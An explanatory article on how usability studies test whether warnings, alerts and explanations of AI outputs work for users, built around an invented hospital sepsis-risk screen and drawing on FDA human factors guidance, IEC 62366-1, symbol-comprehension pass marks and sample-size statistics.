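# Usability testing as evidence that warnings, alerts and explanations of AI outputs work for users

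## What a usability study of an AI system tests

Usability testing means evaluating a product by watching people use it. The participants resemble the product's real users, the tasks resemble real tasks, and observers record what goes wrong. Website designers use it to make pages easier to navigate. In medicine, aviation and other fields where a user's mistake can injure someone, its main purpose is safety. In those fields it is part of human factors engineering, which applies knowledge of people's abilities and limits to designing equipment.

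AI systems that read scans, predict illness or answer questions are sometimes wrong, and makers often address that risk by showing users a warning about the system's limits, an explanation of the output, or a control for rejecting it. All of these depend on how users respond, so a maker who writes that a warning controls a risk is predicting what users will do, and a usability study can test that prediction. Most of the formal rules for such studies come from the medical device field, while research on driving, aviation, web browsers and chatbots provides further methods and evidence.

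### The sepsis screen

One invented example is a screen at the nurses' station of a hospital ward, with one row for each patient. Every fifteen minutes, an AI model uses pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and laboratory results to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body injures its own organs. Sepsis can kill if treatment comes late. When an estimate passes a set threshold, a red flag appears in the patient's row and a tone sounds. Together, the flag and tone are an alert, a signal during use that something needs immediate attention.

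Three more things on the screen deal with the chance that the model is wrong. The warning is a yellow banner reading "Input data poor", which appears in the row when readings are missing or old. The explanation is a panel beside the flag that lists the readings that raised the estimate most. The nurse can override the flag by clicking a button marked "Reject", which removes it and records that the nurse disagrees. The nurse can also dismiss the alert by clicking a small cross, which closes it without recording a judgement, and may do so only because the tone is annoying.

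In the maker's risk file, one line reads roughly as follows. Hazard: a misleading estimate because of missing readings. Control: the yellow banner.

### From message to action

For that line to be true, the nurse must notice the banner, understand it, believe that it matters for this patient, and then take the readings again.

The classic account of this sequence is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and others published in 1999. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) introduces it as one of several models of how people process warnings. In the later version that Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010) describe in *Preface to the Special Issue*, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver's attention switches to the message and stays there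 long enough to take it in. The next stages, in order, are comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and, possibly, behaviour. The process can stop at any stage. "Notice, understand, believe, act" is a shorter version, with motivation included in the last step.

The simplest reason staff on the ward might not notice the banner is that there is too much around it. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments in which visual clutter near a warning affected how long people took to detect it. They also describe habituation, in which people become less likely to notice a warning the more often they see it. If loose sensor cables are common on the ward, the yellow banner will be there all day, and staff may stop noticing it.

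A nurse can read every word of the banner and still misunderstand it. One nurse might take "Input data poor" to mean that the risk estimate may be wrong, another might take it as a message for the IT department, and a third might read the yellow as "moderate risk". Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of an effective warning: a word that signals danger, the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and instructions for avoiding it. The banner includes only the hazard. It leaves out the consequence, that the patient may be sicker than the estimate suggests, and the instruction to measure the blood pressure again.

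A nurse may also understand the banner but discount it. If it appeared for forty patients last month and all were fine, ignoring it looks reasonable. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, also encourages the nurse to ignore the banner. If the estimate has been right all week, the nurse may assume it is probably right now.

Users may not act on a warning for reasons that have little to do with its message. For example, the nurse may not repeat the measurements because doing so takes several minutes, a patient is vomiting in the next bed and a doctor is on the phone. Mayhorn and Wogalter say that such surroundings, including the involvement of other people, influence whether a warning works.

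Losses add up along the chain. If 90% of the nurses who reach each of the four steps get through it, about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) take the readings again. A researcher who pointed at the banner and asked what it meant would find that 90% answered correctly, and could easily report that the warning works. The calculation is simplified, because the chain is not strictly one-way. Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can remind people of a hazard even when they give it little conscious attention.

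The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, applies a similar chain to AI. Under its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), usability includes whether users can consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply the information a device gives them. FDA adds that when a device uses a complex neural network, users may have no easy way to verify its recommendations. The problem grows when users have little training in reading model outputs, when they must act urgently, and when the maker keeps updating the model.

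### Right outputs, wrong outputs and silence

The safe response to a sepsis flag, unlike that to the acid label, is not the same every time. It depends on whether the flag is right, which the nurse does not know when deciding. There are four possible outcomes, because the flag can be right or wrong and the nurse can follow or dismiss it.

| | Nurse accepts the flag | Nurse overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
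| Flag is right (patient has sepsis) | Correct acceptance: treatment starts early | Under-reliance: treatment comes late or never |
| Flag is wrong (patient does not have sepsis) | Over-reliance: the patient gets drugs without need, and the real illness may go unexamined | Correct override: the nurse looks for another cause |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Following incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice can both be serious failures. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) is mainly about over-reliance, but it includes the case of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths.

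A study that merges the four outcomes into one figure can mislead. If the maker reports only that nurses rejected 12% of flags, readers can't tell whether those flags were wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people used AI advice that was right 75% of the time. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% when participants also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input. It rose because participants accepted the advice more often, and they did not get better at spotting bad advice. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

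Some researchers also record what the user thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching away from a right answer after receiving wrong advice. A nurse who wrongly suspected sepsis before seeing a false sepsis flag would not count as over-relying, because the flag did not change the nurse's mind.

A fifth case, not in the table, is a patient who has sepsis but no flag. The model may have wrongly estimated the risk as low, or the software may have produced no estimate because a quality check rejected the readings. FDA warns that the cases such checks discard as low-quality may really be the difficult ones, so that more patients than necessary go without a result. Both situations appear on the ward screen as a row without a flag, unless the banner or some other mark distinguishes them. The nurse has to recognise the deterioration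 without an alert, and may take the missing flag as reassurance. A study in which every sick patient has a flag cannot show whether nurses would recognise deterioration in a patient without one.

### What the testers look for, and when

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the maker did not intend and the user did not expect. A nurse who presses "Reject" in the belief that it only silences the tone has made one. Whether a nurse who accepts a wrong flag has also made one is less clear. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) excludes results that a device failure alone caused, and here the model and the nurse both contributed. (FDA revised this guidance in August 2026 and left its core expectations unchanged, as the consultancy Emergo by UL reported in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices*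 (2026).)

Testers give more weight to critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. On the sepsis screen, responding to a flag and checking the readings when the banner appears are critical tasks, but changing the text size is not. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) shows the table in which a maker lists each task with its possible use error, the harm that could follow, the control, and the test of that control. For the banner, the use error would be trusting an estimate based on old readings, the harm would be late treatment, and the test might be a simulated shift in which one patient's blood pressure is missing.

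Makers test a product at two stages of its development. Formative evaluation takes place during design, to find problems while they are still easy to fix. For example, the maker might show a few nurses a mock-up, discover that some read a yellow banner as "moderate risk", and change the colour and wording before testing again. Summative evaluation, which FDA calls human factors validation testing, tests the final design to show that it is safe to use. If a maker skips formative evaluation and then finds design flaws in the final test, FDA regards that test as, in effect, another formative evaluation.

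Wogalter and colleagues define a summative test more strictly than FDA does. For them, it means releasing the finished warning into its real setting and measuring what people do over a period of time. FDA generally accepts a simulation if it is realistic enough for the results to carry over, and asks for testing in actual use when a simulation would not be adequate.

### Watching, questioning and asking for opinions

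Observing what users do provides the most direct evidence. The testers remove a patient's recent blood pressure from the system so that the banner appears, then watch whether the nurse takes a new reading. This tests every step from noticing the banner to acting on it. Wogalter and colleagues treat observed compliance in real settings as the ideal measure of a warning, but acknowledge that it is too expensive and risky in many cases, perhaps most.

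Testers can't always tell by watching users whether they understood a piece of safety information. For example, the instructions may warn that the model is not meant for pregnant patients, but users can't act on that warning unless the test scenario includes a pregnant patient. Testers therefore ask about it. A question that checks whether the user understood this kind of information is a knowledge task. FDA wants such questions to be open-ended and neutral, such as "Which patients, if any, should you not use this for?" rather than "You wouldn't use this for a pregnant patient, would you?" A right answer shows that the user understands the restriction, but not whether they would remember it at the bedside.

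Testers can also interview users about what they thought of the product. Interviews are good at uncovering the causes of errors. For example, a nurse who missed the banner may be able to explain that it looked like part of the page header. Interviews also reveal near misses. FDA observes that users often complete the critical tasks without error and then describe something confusing that could have caused one.

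Satisfaction scores are much weaker evidence of safety because they do not reflect mistakes that users failed to notice. FDA describes a user who makes several use errors and afterwards has no complaints. A nurse who accepted a wrong flag may leave the session believing that the screen correctly identified a case of sepsis, and give it the highest score. Removing the yellow banner might raise the score, because the nurses would have fewer interruptions.

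Asking more rating questions does not necessarily help. Wogalter and colleagues report strong correlations between people's ratings of a product's hazard, the likelihood of injury and their own likelihood of complying with the warning, which suggests that these questions all measure one impression. In clinical AI, Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, separate task performance, which testers can measure objectively, from user experience, and note that self-reports are prone to bias. They still want both measured because the two affect each other. For example, a system that doctors find tiresome also tends to slow them down. But a high rating cannot replace a record of what the nurse did with the patient whose readings were missing.

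### Four views of what a study must show

People who accept these terms still disagree about what a maker has to demonstrate. One view, represented by FDA's guidance on medical devices, is that the maker should watch typical users perform every critical task and find the cause of every error. A second view is that the maker should set an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as a pass, before the test and include enough participants to support the claim that the product met it. A third view is that the test should include planted errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose, and measure what users decide when they meet one. A fourth view is that safety should not rest on warnings and human override, and that the maker should look for protection in the design of the system.

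Much of the disagreement is about facts. A few knowledge tasks provide strong evidence if nurses who understand the banner nearly always take the readings again, but weak evidence if many understand it and carry on regardless. Planted errors would matter less if the panel of reasons reliably helped nurses catch wrong flags. Any test in a mock ward assumes that people behave there roughly as they would on a real ward at four in the morning. The maker can also replace the model without changing the interface, so a nurse who had learned when to doubt the old model may be wrong about when to doubt the new one.

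## First view: watch typical users and find the cause of every error

Medical device regulators hold the first view, and FDA has published a detailed method for it. The sepsis screen passes if the final test shows no error that could both cause serious harm and be prevented or reduced by changing the design. FDA sets no permitted error rate.

### Why causes matter more than counts

Engineers usually rate a risk by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity. FDA considers the likelihood of a use error very difficult to determine, partly because many use errors are found only by watching people use the device. It therefore asks makers to decide which errors need attention based on how severe the harm could be. If a nurse who misreads the banner could leave a patient with sepsis untreated, the maker should address that error even if the design team thinks it unlikely.

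Design teams are also poor at guessing which errors users will make. A team can spend a day listing ways to misuse the sepsis screen and still miss the one that matters, because nobody on the team is a tired nurse seeing it for the first time. FDA says use errors are often "surprising" to analysts, and wants every test to include a way to catch unexpected ones.

A maker who knows the cause of an error also knows what to change. Suppose that 13 of 15 nurses respond correctly to the banner. The maker can't tell from that score of 87% whether to move the banner, reword it or show it less often. With a pass mark of 85%, the maker could even sell the screen unchanged, when a different colour might have removed the problem. If two careful volunteers make errors in a test room, many more people will probably make them once thousands of nurses use the screen.

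### Planning the test

The maker begins with a use-related risk analysis, breaking the work into tasks and identifying how each could go wrong. FDA's example divides the use of a blood glucose meter into seven tasks, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. For the sepsis screen, the tasks might include seeing the flag, reading the estimate, checking for a banner, examining the patient and calling a doctor. For each task, the team asks what the nurse has to perceive, work out and physically do, since any of these can fail. The team also looks for problems that similar products have already caused, using sources such as complaint files, interviews, visits to watch people use existing devices, and MAUDE, FDA's database of reports about device problems.

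The team enters the results in the risk table. In the template that Fiala and Maiorana presented, the maker also rates the severity of each harm, marks each task as critical or not, and names the scenario or knowledge task that will test each control. The entry beside the yellow banner might be "Scenario 4, blood pressure missing". A reviewer can then follow the hazard from the table to a test result.

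The choice of critical tasks matters because the final test has to cover all of them and may leave out other tasks. Even reading the panel of reasons could be a critical task, for example, because a nurse might see "high pulse" there, put it down to pain and reject a correct flag. FDA expects the list of critical tasks to change as the design develops and the team learns more about how people use the device.

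FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This is a practical minimum for finding most of an interface's problems, but far too few to show that an error is rare. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use the device. Nurses respond to the sepsis flags, doctors decide on treatment and technicians set the threshold, so the sepsis screen would need 45 people. The maker's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where all the real users are employees. For a US application, participants should live in the United States, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries.

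Participants should use the final version of everything, including the manual and the training. If the maker changes the banner's colour after the test, the evidence comes from a different screen than the one users will see.

The test setting should include whatever could affect performance on a real ward. FDA mentions dim lighting, several alarms at once, distractions and other work to do at the same time. Participants should receive the same training as real users, then wait before the test, because people forget. An hour's wait is enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. If hospitals will show new staff a ten-minute video about the sepsis screen, participants should watch the same video and perhaps come back for the test the next day.

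Before the test, the maker also defines success for each task, although there is no pass mark for the group as a whole. For the banner, success might mean that the nurse measures the blood pressure again before relying on the estimate.

### Running the session

During the scenarios, the nurse works as independently as possible and the moderator does not interfere. In some usability tests, participants think aloud, describing their thoughts as they work. FDA accepts this in formative evaluation but not in the final test, because people do not normally use devices that way. A nurse who has to comment on every row may read the banner more carefully than she would at work. The manual should be within reach if it would be within reach on the ward, but nobody should tell the nurse to open it.

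Observers record errors, repeated attempts, visible confusion and close calls, in which the nurse starts to go wrong and then recovers. For example, the nurse might move to the next patient, then notice the banner and come back. Observers time a task only if its speed matters clinically, as it does for responding to a sepsis flag but not for changing the text size.

The maker should use knowledge tasks only for information that no scenario could test, such as FDA's example of a warning not to use a device in an oxygen-rich environment. The maker can easily stage a scenario in which the sepsis screen is missing a blood pressure reading, so asking nurses what the banner means is not enough.

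The interview comes after the last scenario, because asking about the banner earlier would prompt the nurse to look for it. The interviewer asks first about the device as a whole, then about each critical task, and then about every error the observers saw. FDA suggests wording such as "What happened? How did that happen?" The interviewer should accept every answer without judgement, since a nurse who feels blamed may blame herself and leave out what confused her.

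### From an error to its cause

The testers then combine the observations, the answers to the knowledge tasks and the interviews to find the root cause of each error. The cause is usually a feature of the interface. Four nurses might all fail to take a new blood pressure reading, each for a different reason.

| The nurse's explanation | Root cause | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't see it." | The banner is too far from the estimate | Move it and test again |
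| "I thought it meant low risk." | The banner looks like a level of risk | Redesign it and test again |
| "It's always there and the patients are fine." | The banner appears for harmless gaps in the data | Show it less often and test again |
| "There was no blood pressure cuff in the room." | The test room lacked equipment | Record a test artefact and equip the room |

These four cases would count the same in an error rate. The last two resemble two of FDA's hypothetical examples. In one, a user ignores an overheating warning because of repeated false alarms, and the suggested remedies include reducing them. In the other, a participant does not check an expiry date because he does not expect a test to include expired parts. FDA accepts that such an error is an artefact of the test, but a maker who gives this explanation many times may have to repeat the test in more realistic conditions.

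Root-cause analysis depends on judgement, which is the method's main weakness. FDA acknowledges that some users do not notice their errors, cannot explain them or give explanations that do not help. The maker also analyses its own test, and blaming an error on the test conditions costs it less than redesigning the product. FDA reduces this risk by asking for an account of every error that could have caused harm, so that its reviewers can disagree with the maker's analysis. But a reviewer who did not watch the test depends on the maker's description of what happened.

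### What counts as a pass

FDA calls the final test primarily qualitative. Testers record use errors, but they do not aim to measure how often each one occurs or to meet a numerical criterion. A device can therefore fail because of a single error, if that error could cause serious harm and the maker could prevent it by changing the design.

A device can also pass after several people have made the same error. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, participants prick a finger to test their blood sugar without first using a disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and know the risk of infection, but they say, "that's just not how I do it." FDA considers the remaining risk, which it calls residual risk, acceptable because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. The maker has to show both that reducing the risk further is impossible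 or impractical and that the benefits outweigh it.

The maker of the sepsis screen would find that argument harder to make. Some nurses may ignore the banner out of habit, as the people with the wipes did. But the maker could still change the screen, for example by hiding the estimate until someone enters a new reading.

When a test reveals a problem, the easiest response is to add a sentence to the manual or a slide to the training. FDA does not accept such a change, whether made or promised, without new test data showing that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Participants in the first test already had a manual and the normal training, and they made the error anyway. The new sentence is untested, and users may skip or misread it too. FDA also ranks information and training below design changes, because the manual may not be at hand and people forget their training. For similar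 reasons, a maker cannot justify selling a device with a known, fixable flaw by promising to correct it in the next version.

### Two nurses misread the banner

Suppose 15 nurses take part in the final test of the sepsis screen. In the fourth scenario, one patient's blood pressure reading is six hours old. The model estimates a 4% risk of sepsis, and the yellow banner "Input data poor" appears beside the number. Thirteen nurses measure the blood pressure again. The other two look at the row and move on to the next patient.

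In the interview, both nurses say they saw the banner and took it to mean "low risk". One explains that red means high risk on this screen, so she assumed yellow meant lower risk. The other read "poor" together with the 4% and thought the patient had a poor chance of having sepsis. The observers had missed a close call by a third nurse, who did measure the blood pressure. She says she made the same mistake at first and corrected herself when she noticed the time of the last reading.

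The testers trace the problem to three design features. The banner is in the same column as the risk estimate, its colour looks like part of the risk scale, and a reassuring number remains beside it. The possible harm is serious because a patient whose blood pressure has fallen since the last reading might wait hours for treatment.

Someone at the company suggests adding a training slide that reads "Yellow means missing data". The slide would leave all three features in place and would still need a new test. The designers instead replace the banner with a grey message outside the risk column: "Blood pressure 6 hours old. Measure again." They also replace the 4% with "No estimate" until a nurse enters a new reading.

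The new design could cause new errors. A nurse might take "No estimate" to mean that the patient does not need monitoring, or stop noticing the message if it appears too often. The designers therefore try the new design with five nurses, then arrange another final test. FDA lets the maker limit this test to the parts of the device that the change affects. The maker recruits 15 new nurses, because the first group now knows what the message is for. The scenarios include a patient with an old blood pressure reading, another with a missing laboratory result, and a third with complete readings and a low estimate. The third tests whether nurses can still tell a low risk from an unknown one.

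If all 15 nurses respond correctly and none reports confusion, the maker records the cause, the change and the new result in the risk table. If one nurse still misreads the message, the maker has to find out why before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. FDA describes a similar sequence for a hypothetical infusion pump. Three participants began to flush the tubing while it was still connected to the patient, and two others found the same screen confusing but made no error. All five suggested improvements. The maker revised the screen, and nobody had trouble with it in the second test.

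The misreading showed up because the scenario included poor data. If every red flag in the test is correct, a nurse who accepts them all without thinking will complete every task successfully. FDA asks makers to consider rare scenarios in which an error could cause serious harm, and a wrong flag would fit that description. But its general method for devices has no specific instruction to test how users respond to wrong AI outputs.

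### What changed in 2026

FDA issued two documents in 2026. The first, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, covers which evidence a maker sends to the agency. FDA published it on 29 May and began to apply it on 1 August. Like the main guidance, it is not legally binding. According to Lenz's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), makers had long been unsure when to include a test, especially for devices that reach the market because they resemble an existing one.

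Makers now place each submission in one of three categories by answering up to four questions, which Fiala and Maiorana explained at a public meeting in July:

- At Decision Point A, the maker asks whether the submission modifies an existing device. If so, the next question is B. For a new device, it is usually C.
- At Decision Point B, the maker asks whether the change affects the interface, the users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labelling. If it affects none of them, the submission is in Category 1.
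- At Decision Point C, the maker asks whether a new device has critical tasks, or whether a modification adds or affects any. If not, the submission is in Category 2.
- At Decision Point D, the maker considers the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of the existing risk controls, and decides whether FDA should see a validation test. If so, the submission is in Category 3. Otherwise, it is in Category 2.

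A Category 1 submission needs only a conclusion and a short summary. One of FDA's examples of this category is an improved detection algorithm with no change to the screen. A Category 2 submission also needs a description of the users and the interface, a summary of known use problems and the maker's reasons for not submitting a test. Category 3 requires the full report, including the risk analysis and the validation test.

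Decision Point D is the main change from the 2022 draft, under which a new or affected critical task led straight to Category 3. A maker can now argue that a test is unnecessary because people have used similar controls safely for years. Fiala and Maiorana gave the example of a new single-use blood lancet with a blade that retracts automatically. It has critical tasks but is simple and resembles products already on sale, so it belongs in Category 2. A drug pump whose controls move from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen belongs in Category 3, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

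The sepsis screen would probably belong in Category 3 because it is new, has critical tasks, and involves monitoring patients, which FDA treats as a sign of complexity. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists other reasons to test, including novel technology, a new setting, and recent recalls or complaints due to use error. FDA has not defined complexity precisely. Fiala and Maiorana explained that features such as AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what the word means.

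Specialists disagree about how much work Decision Point D will save. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, welcomes it as formal acceptance of an argument her consultancy had already used successfully. Lenz expects FDA and makers to disagree about complex interfaces with a long record of safe use. In her experience, FDA's reviewers expect to see human factors results anyway, and she thinks more devices may need a test.

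A device's category does not change how its maker should test it. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed this when asked whether a Category 1 device must meet the same testing standard as a similar Category 3 device. FDA also recommends that makers keep their human factors records even when they do not submit them. Lenz sees this as a sign that inspectors may examine the records more closely.

FDA released the second document, the revision of the main guidance, on 3 August. According to the consultancy Research Collective, FDA's table of changes lists updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of an appendix with an outline for the final report. Makers can now find the outline in the May guidance. Emergo by UL adds that "risk control measures" has replaced "risk management measures" throughout.

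Many stored copies of the guidance are still the 2016 text. Its steps for planning, running and analysing a test are still sound, since both consultancies found FDA's approach to testing essentially unchanged. Anyone who quotes a particular rule, such as the minimum of 15 participants, should still check the wording in the August version. This matters most for definitions, such as that of abnormal use, which is now a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. A maker could not call it abnormal use when nurses dismiss the banner if a better screen would change what they do.

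### AI devices without a critical task

Some AI devices have no critical tasks. For example, a device might sort photographs of minor skin complaints so that a clinic can book appointments of the right length. If a misunderstanding could waste time but not cause serious harm, the maker may not need to submit a full validation test. The maker may still claim that a message on the screen controls a risk, such as the device putting blurred photographs in the wrong category.

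Appendix D of FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers makers who use a usability evaluation to support a claim that such information works for users. The evaluation should show that users can find and apply the information, and that they understand and interpret it correctly in the context of real clinical decisions. It would therefore not be enough to point to the message and ask users what it means.

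Makers can choose a method other than the full validation test, but should fix the protocol and analysis plan in advance and explain why the method is suitable. For a complex device with several controls in sequence, FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they did next. Makers may also need to address any risk from misuse or misinterpretation, even if the harm would not be serious, which is a lower threshold for concern than in the main guidance.

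Elsewhere in the draft, FDA warns that an explanation can seriously mislead users if the maker has not designed it well and tested it with them. The panel of reasons on the sepsis screen therefore needs its own evidence. FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If the model often misses sepsis in older patients, a warning about this on the screen may not make the device acceptable, even if every nurse reads and understands it.

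These recommendations were not final in early October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising the draft was one of FDA's top priorities for the following twelve months. Makers should check for a final version before relying on Appendix D.

### The international standard and a guide for AI

Outside the United States, many makers follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard from 2015 for the usability engineering of medical devices. The review *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* outlines the standard's process. The maker describes the users and how they will use the device, identifies possible use errors and hazardous situations, and compares the risks with acceptability criteria set in advance. The maker then improves the design and safety information, using formative evaluation along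 the way and a summative evaluation at the end. FDA's method has much the same structure, and the August revision brought its definitions closer to the standard's.

*Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* (Noh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that followed both the standard and FDA's guidance. The device, made in Korea, measures blood flow with an ultrasound patch on the skin. Fifteen anaesthesiologists from eight institutions worked through 49 tasks in a simulated operating room as observers watched from behind a one-way mirror. Each session included 15 minutes of training, five minutes to try out the device and a ten-minute wait before the tasks began. The wait was much shorter than the one-hour gap that FDA considers acceptable for some devices.

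The participants completed 98.2% of the tasks. If all 15 attempted all 49 tasks, about 13 of the 735 attempts failed. Noh and colleagues counted a task as a success even when the participant had a close call, so the percentage hides some of the events that a root-cause analysis is meant to explain. They did interview the participants about their errors. Some had trouble with the orientation of the probe, which the researchers attributed to habits from earlier devices and not to the complexity of the interface. FDA's main guidance warns that use errors become more likely when a device works differently from what users expect. Under FDA's approach, if anaesthesiologists bring the same habit to the device at work, the maker should still see whether a different probe would prevent the error.

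IEC 62366-1 was not written with AI in mind. Wekenborg and colleagues point out that most principles for evaluating devices predate medical AI, and that usability frameworks such as IEC 62366-1 focus more on the laboratory than on everyday care. In 2026, a team including Rebecca Mathias and Stephen Gilbert published a practical guide in *NEJM AI* to fill part of this gap. They drew on existing standards, regulatory guidance, research on AI in healthcare and discussions with experts.

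TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises the risks the team identified. Users may misunderstand an opaque output, trust the system too much or too little, or adopt its recommendations uncritically because of automation bias. Over time, they may lose skills, suffer stress from the technology or start using the system for purposes the maker never intended. Changes to the system and differences between its operating modes can also lead to errors.

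A validation test like FDA's can reveal some of these problems, such as the two nurses' misunderstanding of the banner. But an afternoon's test cannot show whether nurses will become worse at recognising sepsis after a year with the screen, or whether a hospital will start using it to decide who can go home. Mathias and colleagues therefore recommend that makers keep watching for misuse and over-reliance after a device goes on sale. They also want makers to define which tasks belong to the human and which to the system, provide a safe fallback if the system fails, and tell users clearly when it changes. The team plans to test these recommendations in pilot projects with AI-enabled devices.

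## Second view: set a pass mark in advance and test enough people to support it

On the second view, "the banner works" is a claim about how many nurses respond to the banner correctly, and the maker has to test enough nurses to support that claim.

By that standard, the yellow banner's 13 out of 15 is weak evidence. A banner that works for only 64% of nurses would still score 13 or more in about one test in twenty.

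The counts are also weak evidence that the redesign helped, even if all 15 nurses in the second test respond correctly to the new screen. If the redesign made no difference and two of the 30 nurses would fail with either screen, chance alone would put both in the first group 24% of the time. The interviews give good reasons to think the new screen is better, but the increase from 13 correct responses to 15 adds little to them.

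The maker has to choose the pass mark before testing, because choosing 85% after seeing a score of 87% guarantees a pass. Repeating the test until the banner passes is a less obvious way to cheat. If a banner falls just short of the mark and has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The protocol should therefore fix the pass mark, the number of attempts, what counts as a correct response, and which participants the analysis includes.

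### Safety symbols

The best-known pass marks come from tests of safety symbols, the pictures on machines and packaging that warn of hazards such as high voltage. IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) gives the criteria in the draft of the US standard ANSI Z535.3. At least 85% of responses should be correct, and no more than 5% should be critical confusions, which are misreadings that could lead someone into danger.

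The second limit matters because some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. A nurse who thinks "Input data poor" is a message to the IT department has misunderstood the warning, but one who thinks it means "low risk" is falsely reassured about a patient who may be getting worse. In the example, two of 15 nurses (13%) made the second mistake, so the banner fails the 5% criterion even though it meets the 85% one.

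Researchers also use a lower mark of 67%, but they disagree about where it comes from. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* attributes it to ISO 3864, an international standard on safety colours and signs, while *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* attributes it to ISO 9186-1, the standard for testing whether people understand symbols. The current edition of ISO 9186-1, *Graphical symbols* (2014), leaves the required score to the body adopting the symbol. The earlier edition, *Graphical symbols* (2001), directed readers to the committee's secretary for the criteria. A maker who claims to have met "the ISO 9186 pass mark" should be able to name the body that set it.

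ISO 9186-1 provides a careful method for asking people what a symbol means. Each respondent sees one version of the symbol, with a photograph or a few words about where it would appear, and answers in writing the question "What do you think this symbol means?" Respondents may write "Don't know". If the symbol calls for an action, they also write what they would do. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

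The choice of mark can decide whether a sign passes. Of the 22 signs in *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, 13 reached 67% comprehension and only five exceeded 85%. The "overhead obstacle" sign failed both marks, with 35% of workers choosing the right meaning and 39% choosing "falling object hazard". In *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, only "No smoking" met both marks, and seven other signs met the lower one. *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, a study of the symbols printed on malaria tests, applied marks of 67% and then 50% because earlier researchers had used each.

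Some messages may never reach 85%. IIID thought symbols such as "biohazard", "laser" and "radio frequency" were very unlikely to reach it with the general public, since these hazards are unfamiliar and hard to draw. Doubt about a model's estimate is just as hard to draw, so a maker should not assume that an icon for it will do better than the laser symbol.

### How many people a claim needs

Studies of symbols often compare the raw score directly with the pass mark. For example, *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* passed any picture that at least 45 of 52 participants understood. That is 87% of the participants, but the pass mark is meant for the whole population, and another 52 people might have scored lower.

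The simplest calculation gives the chance of seeing a problem at all. If a problem affects a share p of users, each participant has a chance of 1 − p of avoiding it, and n participants all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 15 participants, the probability of seeing a problem at least once is 0.79 if it affects 10% of users, 0.54 if it affects 5%, and 0.14 if it affects 1%.

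The same formula applies when no one fails the test. Suppose 15 nurses take it and all pass. If the true failure rate were 18%, this would happen about 5% of the time, and less often at any higher rate. Statisticians call 18% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. So the maker can say with reasonable confidence only that fewer than about one nurse in five would fail.

To find how many clean runs a stronger claim needs, set (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 or less and solve for n:

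n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, a test needs 59 participants with no failures. A claim of below 1% needs 299. In general, if n participants all succeed, the test supports a failure rate below about 3/n. If one participant fails, the 5% claim needs 93 participants instead of 59.

When some participants fail, the calculation needs the full binomial distribution, but the idea is the same. The 95% lower bound is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. If 46 of 50 participants answer correctly, the score is 92% and the lower bound is about 83%. The result does not rule out a true rate of 85%, because a group of 50 would still score 46 or more about 11% of the time if only 85% of users understood the message. The message therefore passes if the criterion is a score of at least 85%, but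 fails if the criterion is a lower bound of at least 85%, which would require 47 correct answers.

| Correct responses | Score | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 15 | 87% | 64% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 82% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 45 of 52 | 87% | 76% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 83% |
| 47 of 50 | 94% | 85% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

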